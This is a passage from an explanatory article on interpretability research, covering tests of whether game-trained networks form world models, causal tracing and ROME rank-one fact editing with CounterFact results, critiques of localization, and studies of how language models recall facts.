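| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
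| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Othello-GPT therefore passes the test when trained on random games. Li and Nanda obtained their best-known results in that network, so the paper supports those results even though its overall conclusion is sceptical. The network almost always treats different move sequences that lead to the same position alike, regardless of how its local rules work.

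When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the championship network's moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, while the random-game network completed 97%. They say that older tests show the two networks performing similarly, but Li's probes had already found a difference, with error rates of 11.4% for the championship network and 1.7% for the random-game network.

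Some of the gap may come from the test. The random-game network learned to give all legal moves about the same probability, so a threshold of 1% separates legal moves from illegal ones. The championship network learned to predict what good players do, so a legal but foolish move can fall below the threshold. The test positions also came from random games, which are very different from championship play. The moves that led to a position may also reveal how skilled the players are, so a network trained on human games could predict better by treating two histories of the same position differently. None of this explains the illegal moves after a detour. The championship network also had less than a hundredth as many training games, so the comparison can't show whether the kind of data or the amount hampered it.

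The Manhattan networks give a clearer reason for caution about probes. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-path network and 99% of the time in the random-walk network. Nearly every next turn the networks predicted was legal. Yet the street map the team reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Adding mistakes at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

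A low compression score didn't always mean that a network was fragile. The random-walk network scored only 0.50, but it still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were random detours. In the shortest-path network, random detours at 1% of turns cut valid routes from 99% to 69%. The compression test is strict, because one rejected turn in any of the 30 continuations counts as a failure. With single-turn continuations, the random-walk network would have scored 100%. It seems to have a map that is good enough to recover from most detours but inconsistent over long routes.

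The choice of threshold is another weakness. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences instead of such thresholds, and warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a world model is sound. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes from this literature that there is no agreed standard and different tests can give different answers.

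*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes another test. It repeatedly fits a trained model to small synthetic datasets and examines what the model learns from them. If a network's computation is organised around the Othello board, for example, the network should readily learn a new task that depends on the board, and give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, calls the evidence for world models "at best mixed" and reports that a network trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately but showed no understanding of Newtonian physics. Because the 2025 test measures what a network easily learns next, it could miss a board that Othello-GPT relies on to choose moves but uses poorly in a new task.

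### Othello in models with billions of parameters

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained models from seven families on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The last three had 7 billion parameters. They tested versions with and without pretraining on ordinary text. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time.

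Pretraining on text did not help much. When the models were trained on all the championship games, pretraining raised GPT-2's error rate from 5.6% to 13.6% and lowered Mistral's from 4.2% to 3.3%. Every model found it harder to predict two moves in a row. Even after training on all the random games, the models got between 2.8% and 6.2% of these predictions wrong.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear mapping from one model's final activations to another's, rather than training probes to read the board. They then measured how similar the two sets of activations became. On random games, the similarity after mapping ranged from 73% to 97% across pairs of models. They take this as evidence that the models had learned the same board.

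The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Two networks could have similar activations because both represent the move number or the list of occupied squares. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. When trained on that many random games, they made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time, so they can't all have represented the board accurately and used it reliably. The table of similarities doesn't include an untrained network, which would have been a useful control, as it was for Li's probes.

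The authors also show examples in which the token whose embedding is closest to that of the predicted square belongs to a neighbouring square. This suggests that the models learned something about the layout of the board, but not that they tracked the discs on it. The study does show that much larger models can learn to predict legal moves. The evidence that a network both represents the board and uses that representation still comes mainly from the 25-million-parameter network.

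### From Othello to chess

Karvonen (2024) extended the approach to chess by training networks on game transcripts. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* describes the evidence as coming from both the networks' outputs and probes. Karvonen also provided causal evidence by editing a network's internal representation of the board and checking its next moves. The network was trained on human games, and its activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill. The skill estimate makes it more plausible that networks trained on human games use a game's history for more than working out the position.

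In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves and that, in some positions, these representations are crucial to its choice of move. Leela receives the board as input, with one token for each square, so the finding concerns planning on a known board rather than inferring the board from a list of moves.

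### States of the world in ordinary language models

A model trained on general text has to represent more kinds of situation than anyone can list in advance, so researchers test for particular properties. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The probes could use the activations at a name to estimate where a place is or when a historical figure died.

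This evidence comes mainly from probes and concerns a different ability from the one in Othello. Rome's location stays the same throughout a text, so a model can learn it once and recall it, whereas the Othello network has to work out who owns each square anew in each game, because the owner can change with every move.

Tracking who or what is where in a story is a closer parallel to tracking an Othello board. Researchers used interventions to find the box-tracking circuit in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stories in which two characters each put a drink into a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They moved activations from one story to another and checked whether the model's answers about each character's beliefs changed as predicted.

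In their account, the model marks characters, objects and drinks by the order in which they appear, then uses these marks to look up the answer. The evidence is causal and comes from a model thousands of times larger than Othello-GPT, but it is limited to short stories with a fixed structure. The mechanism resembles a list of which character goes with which object and drink, which is enough to answer these questions but much less than a full model of the scene.

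Vafa and colleagues tested large language models using only their answers. They gave eight models puzzles about three people and three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". When two different sets of clues leave the same seating arrangements possible, a coherent model should accept the same further clues after either set.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
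|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but it often gave inconsistent answers when the clues allowed several arrangements. The paper takes this as evidence that a model can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model.

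The low compression scores look worse than they are, because a model failed a case if it was inconsistent about any one of five further clues. Suppose a model judges each clue correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It gives the same verdict in both versions of the puzzle if it is right twice or wrong twice, so the chance of passing all five comparisons is

$$(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)^5 \approx 0.37$$

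A model that is usually right could therefore score 0.37, which is higher than GPT-4's 0.21. The scores show that these models applied the clues unreliably, but not whether they lacked a representation of the seats or had one and made mistakes in reasoning about it. To find out, researchers would have to find the arrangement inside a model and edit it, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how consistently current models would answer.

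## Tracing a fact to a layer and rewriting it

An edit to Othello-GPT's internal board representation changes its activations for only one run. Meng and colleagues wanted to permanently change facts that GPT-2 XL had learned, so they had to choose which of its 48 layers to alter the weights in. They developed causal tracing to find where the model retrieves a fact, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to rewrite the fact there. They took the success of the edits as confirmation that the tracing had found the right place, but later researchers have disputed that inference.

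### Three runs on one sentence

Each fact in the study has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being in a city) and an object (Seattle). Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that takes three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses much of the information about which building the sentence concerns. The probability of "Seattle" falls. For GPT-J, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, report a fall from 92.3% to 0.1% on this prompt.
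3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter overwrites one internal state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. Everything after it computes normally.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means that restoring this one state is enough to recover part of the lost probability.

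Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, using ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored states at every layer and token. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored those outputs in ten neighbouring layers at once.

| What they restored | Where the effect was measured | Average rise in probability |
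|---|---|---|
| One residual stream state | Subject's last token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Outputs of ten MLP layers | Subject's last token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Outputs of ten attention layers | Subject's last token | 1.6 points |
| Outputs of ten attention layers | Prompt's last token, around layer 32 | 8.0 points |

The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model predicts the answer from that position. The effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. In the example, this token is "le", the end of "Needle", and the model has not yet processed the words indicating that the answer is a city.

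A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers are essential at that token. The team restored a state there while holding all of the token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. So the early states help only because later MLP layers process them, and by the higher layers that processing has already happened. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

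From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The traces looked similar in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first few layers had a clearer effect at the subject's last token than in GPT-2 XL.

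The layers and tokens that matter most seem to vary from fact to fact. When the team restored ten MLP layers at the location that worked best on average, the probability of the right answer rose to 15.0%. When they chose the best location separately for each fact, it rose to 23.6%, though picking the highest of many noisy measurements inflates that number.

### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

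Of the two matrices in an MLP layer, ROME changes only the second, *W*. It treats the vector that enters *W* as a key, which identifies the subject, and the vector that leaves *W* as a value, which holds facts about that subject. (These are not the keys and values of an attention head.)

Let the columns of *K* be the keys that the layer already stores and the columns of *V* their values. Suppose that *W* fits these pairs as well as any matrix can, meaning that it minimises the total squared error between *WK* and *V*. Training doesn't explicitly aim for this, so it is an idealisation. It implies

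$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

where ⊤ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The editor now wants a new matrix *W′* that sends one chosen key *k* to a new value *v* and otherwise keeps the total error as small as possible. The standard method for minimising under a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

$$W' K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k^{\top}$$

Write *C* for $KK^{\top}$, which records how often and how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{\top}$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$, the inverse of *C*, gives the update:

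$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

The condition $W'k = v$ then determines Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top} k}$$

The numerator is the value the editor wants minus the value the layer gives now. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the layer maps *k* exactly to *v*. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, the simplest kind of change to a matrix.

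The team estimated *C* from 100,000 keys that the model produced while processing Wikipedia text. For *k*, they ran the model on short random texts that ended with the subject's name and averaged the keys at the last token. They found *v* by gradient descent. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they adjusted the layer's output at "le" until the model completed the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discouraged changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that it would still describe the Needle as a tower. The formula above only stores the resulting vector. The search finds a vector that makes the model answer "Paris", and it can use everything the later layers do with that vector.

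### A two-dimensional example

Take a layer with two-dimensional keys and values, in which *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, so that every key currently returns itself. The editor wants *k* = (1, 0) to return *v* = (0, 2). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

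| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The edit doesn't change the value for the unrelated key, because that key is perpendicular to *k*. The related key overlaps with *k*, so its value does change, and here it becomes exactly the value meant for the edited subject. In general, the edit shifts the value for any other key *q* by Λ times the number $k^{\top}C^{-1}q$.

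The matrix *C* shifts this damage away from common keys. If keys like (0.6, 0.8) were far more common than others in the text used to estimate *C*, the same edit would leave that key almost unchanged, but it would move (0, 1) to about (0.75, −0.5). The edit can't protect both keys in two dimensions. A real MLP layer has thousands of dimensions, so an edit can avoid many more keys, though not all of them.

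An edit can also damage other facts about the same subject. When a sentence begins with "The Space Needle", the key at "le" is the same whether the sentence continues with the tower's city, height or architect, because the model hasn't processed those later words yet. The edited layer therefore returns the new value in every case, and only the penalty in the search for *v* protects the other facts. After the team edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

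### Results on CounterFact

On an existing question-answering benchmark, ROME performed about as well as other editing methods. But that benchmark checked for damage with randomly chosen unrelated questions, which an edit is unlikely to disturb. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. One of them places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. They test generalisation by rewording the statement, and specificity by asking about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society, for which the model's answer should still be Ankara.

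The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited model passed each test. The model passes on the inserted statement and its paraphrases if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It passes on the neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is still correct, if it gives the old answer the higher probability.

| Model and method | Inserted statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
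|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The GPT-2 XL results cover 7,500 records and the GPT-J results 2,000. Ordinary and constrained fine-tuning both trained the MLP weights of one layer on the new statement, but the constrained version limited how far each weight could move. Ordinary fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases but spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects, most severely in GPT-J. The constrained version protected neighbouring subjects but failed on about half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both, though its score on neighbouring subjects fell by 2.7 percentage points in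 GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

Like the logit difference, these tests compare only two answers, and they show which is ahead but not by how much. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the wording used for the edit, but 62.7 on paraphrases. The edits also work in only one direction. A model edited on "The Space Needle is in" needs a second edit to change its answer when a prompt gives the city and asks for the landmark.

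Fifteen volunteers compared passages that GPT-2 XL wrote after it was edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find the ROME passage more consistent with the inserted fact, but they tended to find it somewhat less fluent. This loss of fluency did not show up in the automatic measure.

### Editing as a test of location

ROME edits facts well on CounterFact. To get evidence about where facts are stored, Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to the peak in the MLP traces. They concluded that they accurately understood where and how the model stores facts.

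They also trained the attention weights in layer 33, near the peak of the late attention effect, to make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model repeated the new statement but failed on paraphrases and related prompts, which is the expected result if late attention only passes the fact along. However, they made this edit with constrained fine-tuning rather than ROME, and constrained fine-tuning of MLP weights also generalised poorly, so the failure may be due to the method rather than to editing attention.

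Hase and colleagues saw a gap in the layer-by-layer test. It compares two averages over many facts, which can peak at the same layer even if the tracing and editing results are unrelated for any single fact. Suppose that one fact traces to layer 3 and another to layer 9, but edits to both work best at layer 6. The average trace would still point to layer 6. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact and editing works best there, then an edit at a given layer should work better for the facts that trace to that layer.

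They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of them, the traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that earlier editing work had used, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They edited each fact separately with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured success with a rewrite score, the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

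$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked very slightly worse for facts that traced more strongly to that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The team then calculated how much of the variance in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect at that layer, or both.

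| Measure of success | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbouring subjects | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The best-known result, in the first row, is less decisive than it looks. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so failures at the last layer presumably account for most of the variance, leaving little for tracing to explain. The rows for paraphrases and for the average score are better evidence, because the layer leaves much more of the variation unexplained there and tracing still adds at most 2.4 percentage points.

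Tracing might still help with a different kind of edit, so Hase and colleagues tried four others. They made the model give the answer it had given under noise, erased the correct answer, strengthened it, or forced the model to give the correct answer even with a noisy subject. The last task has little practical use, but it closely matches a tracing experiment. They ran all five tasks with four editing methods. Adding tracing results to the layer explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in rewrite score than the layer alone, and that maximum came from the task with the noisy subject.

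Even among the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME. This counts against defending tracing on the grounds that facts may be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with tracing measured only at the subject's last token, and with facts located by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. The experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

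### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

A large enough vector added to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit overrides the stored fact in this way and leaves it unchanged. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but it has a different consequence. If any of these layers can hold a new fact, a successful edit to one of them shows that the layer could hold the new fact, but doesn't show where the old one was.

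It is unclear whether layers are so interchangeable. Meng's team cites a study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues (2021) for the claim that exchanging layers changes little, while Hase's team cites the same study for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage. These claims could both be true if swapping neighbouring layers has little effect and swapping distant ones has a large effect.

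Makelov and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect edits to work in the wrong layer. As in the name task, they found directions that change an answer through a pathway the model wasn't using, including ones that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they patched the whole MLP activation instead of the single direction. They also showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction, for a wide range of middle layers. They therefore expect working rank-one edits to exist in these MLP layers whether or not the layers recall the fact.

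The problem extends beyond facts and MLP layers. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studies edits that make Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer questions more truthfully. An earlier method used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added a fixed vector to the output of each. When Wang and Veitch edited 16 random heads in the same way, the edit usually had no noticeable effect, which looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

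The difference vanished when they replaced the fixed vector with a trained edit, optimizing the change to the chosen heads on pairs of true and false answers. The trained edits often worked just as well at random heads as at the selected ones, and nearly as well as an edit trained on all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the edit to all the heads, though none of the five had stood out in the probes. Most single heads did worse, so location matters somewhat, but no one location was responsible for the behaviour.

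Comparing an edit with the same edit at random places is normally a good control, but it gave the wrong answer in this experiment because the edit was weak and used the same activation statistics as the search for the heads. ROME's search for *v* is closer to the trained edits, since it uses gradient descent to find whatever output will produce the new answer. But truthfulness is much broader than recalling one city, so the results for Alpaca don't carry over directly.

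Meng and David Bau, a co-author of the original study, discussed the methods and conclusions with Hase's team before that team's paper came out. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) is the closest thing to a published reply. It studies Mamba, a language model without attention heads or MLP layers. The paper accepts that the places found by patching are not necessarily the best places to edit, and ROME worked over a wide range of Mamba's early and middle layers. But it also reports that location matters. For two of the three matrices the team edited, generalisation fell after about layer 43, roughly where the state at the subject's last token stopped having much effect on the answer.

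That is again an agreement between averages, so it doesn't answer the objection about individual facts. The traces also didn't clearly point to one matrix. One component had its effects mostly at the subject's last token, as MLP layers do in GPT-2 XL, so its matrix was a natural candidate for editing. Edits worked best on a different matrix, which Sharma and colleagues attributed to the larger overall effect of that matrix's output. Success at either matrix could have been counted as agreement with the traces, so the agreement is weak evidence.

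### What the traces still show

Hase and colleagues still see value in causal tracing. In their view, it shows where the model's activations carry information about the fact, which is a separate question from where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They also credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They note that nobody had yet checked this for individual facts, as they did for layers.

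Read this way, the original traces are good evidence that the model has recovered much of the information it needs by the end of the subject's name. They are weaker evidence about where that information is stored, because a restored state contains everything that earlier layers have added and doesn't show which weights supplied it. The experiment with frozen MLP outputs is better evidence about storage because it shows that computation in the MLP layers matters, but it points to a range of layers rather than a single matrix.

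Noise can also put a model into unnatural states, so Sharma and colleagues replaced it with a real subject. For example, they ran the model on a prompt about Pelé, who played soccer, and swapped in states from the same prompt about Michael Jordan, who played basketball. Across 400 facts in Mamba, they still found a strong effect at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers. In a Pythia model of similar size, MLP outputs again mattered at that token and not at the end of the prompt. So the early effect is unlikely to be an artefact of noise.

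Sharma and colleagues speculate that the last token of the subject matters most because models read text in order, and the subject is often unclear until the name ends. The exceptions in GPT-2 XL fit this idea. For the prompt about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was the first word, "Mitsubishi", which already largely identifies the company, rather than the last token, "Electric".

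## Factual recall and fact editing beyond GPT-2

GPT-2 XL gathers many facts about the Space Needle before it processes the words that specify which fact is needed, so later parts of the model have to select one. Editing a stored fact can change the model's answer only through those later parts. They also influence which other answers change.

### Picking one fact about a subject

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this selection in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", for instance, the model has to retrieve "Apple" by the last token.

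The team traced how information reached the last token by blocking its attention to chosen words. They blocked this attention in nine neighbouring layers at once in GPT-2 XL, or five in GPT-J, because information could otherwise reach the token through an adjacent layer.

When the last token could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first and then information about the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

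Geva and colleagues converted the subject's vector into scores for the whole vocabulary and examined the top 50 tokens to see what the vector contained. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the higher layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the output of ten early MLP layers at the subject's last token lowered that share by about 88%, while zeroing ten attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. This is a loose measure of knowledge, since a word can appear in an article without expressing a fact about its subject. But the larger effect of the MLP layers supports the conclusion from causal tracing that they enrich the subject's vector, and it extends this role to earlier layers.

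The last step is extraction. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote an output to the last token that ranked the final answer above every other word. MLP layers did this for only 31.3% of prompts. In the subject's vector, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention does more than copy the most prominent fact.

Some of the knowledge also seems to be stored in the attention heads. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. The test was approximate because it applied the heads to raw token embeddings instead of enriched vectors. If the result is right, editing one MLP matrix leaves part of the old fact in place.

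### Several partial answers that add up

The account by Geva and colleagues suggests that the model uses the relation to look up the right fact at the last token. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less orderly process in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. A third group does both, and the MLP layers at the last token also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest total because all of these components add to its score.

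The heads that read from the subject promote facts about it even when the sentence asks for a different fact. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score for "basketball". The relation heads favour much the same countries whatever the landmark, and patching the top few did not lower performance on average.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that has to say whether a number is divisible by 6. It could add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5:

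| Number | Divisible by 2 | Divisible by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Neither test is enough alone, but the total is positive only for multiples of 6.

The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts, and a prompt counted as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Chughtai and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models and found similar mechanisms. In larger models, the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject, so the separation may weaken with scale.

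Their account also offers a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". A head that reads the Space Needle's vector and writes "Seattle" doesn't help the model answer a prompt that mentions Seattle and should be completed with a landmark. This is consistent with ROME needing a second edit to change the reverse direction, although Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence indirect.

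### When one matrix can stand in for the rest of the model

Dozens of layers lie between an enriched subject and the answer, but for some relations they do something simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace those layers with a single formula for each relation:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here *s* is the subject's vector at a middle layer and *o* is the model's final vector, from which it predicts the answer. The matrix *W* gives how much each number in *o* changes when a number in *s* changes slightly, averaged over eight examples such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". The vector *b* is a fixed offset, and β is a number larger than 1 that corrects for *W* underestimating the changes.

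Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the formula predicted the same first token as the full model for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, neither the formula nor any alternative they tried matched the model on more than 6% of subjects, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The formula did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggest there may be too many possible answers for one layer to encode in this simple way.

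A formula can fit without describing what the model uses, so they also ran it backwards. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final vector *o′* that the model produces for Cat Stevens and changed the subject's vector by

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

(In practice they used an approximate inverse.) Across relations, the correlation between the success of these edits and how well the formula predicted the model's answers was 0.84. For this result, they chose the layer for each relation that made the edits work best. The correlation was weaker when they chose the layer for accurate prediction instead.

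The formula can also recover true facts from a model's activations when the model gives a false answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the same fact. The model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. The formula, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

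### The lookup that resisted explanation

None of this explains how the MLP layers find facts about a name. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work that out neuron by neuron. They studied a narrow task in which a pretrained language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. For athletes whose first name and surname are one token each, they reduced the computation to five MLP layers. These layers take the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and output whether the athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The output was correct for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

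Adding the two names creates a problem. For any linear readout *f* of the sum,

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If the two real players score highly for basketball, then at least one of the invented players must score highly too. The layers have to respond to combinations of names, which takes a nonlinear step. The simplest version is a neuron that computes ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1), where *m* is 1 if the first name is Michael and *j* is 1 if the surname is Jordan. It outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else.

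The team's first hypothesis was that many neurons of this kind act in parallel, each recognising certain names and writing out everything the model knows about them. The second was that early layers scramble the names, much as a hash function does, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and that later layers then look up the sport. Google DeepMind's third post on the project reports the tests:

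| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in parallel | The five layers don't depend on one another | Cutting the paths between them lowered performance significantly |
| Neurons in parallel | The same neurons matter for every fact about a person | Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered were almost unrelated |
| Neurons in parallel | Neurons that affect the answer combine the names themselves | The median neuron did about 23% of the combining, and earlier layers did the rest |
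| Scramble, then look up | Probes can't read the sport until the lookup layers | Probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| Scramble, then look up | Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger MLP outputs |

These results rule out the first hypothesis and the strict form of the second. A weaker form of the second remains possible, in which the early layers partly scramble the names but also carry some information about the sport. Most of the MLP layers went 60 to 70% of the way towards breaking the equation above, which supports this weaker form. The team concedes that it is extremely hard to falsify, which limits how much it explains.

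They did find one neuron that was noticeably more active for baseball players. Replacing its output with its average raised the loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to apparently unrelated text, including the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". In the third post, the team wrote that they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal. The failure is informative because the task lacked much of what usually makes circuits hard to study. It had three possible answers, the relevant layers were known, and the isolated part worked well. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They set out to build MLPs that store chosen facts instead of searching for facts in existing ones.

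### Llama, Qwen and Mamba

The broad outline of recall is easier to test in new models than the details. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing in 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model knew. The DeepSeek models were versions of Llama and Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. None of the 17 was a mixture-of-experts model.

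In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect, as in the original study. In Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through early attention.

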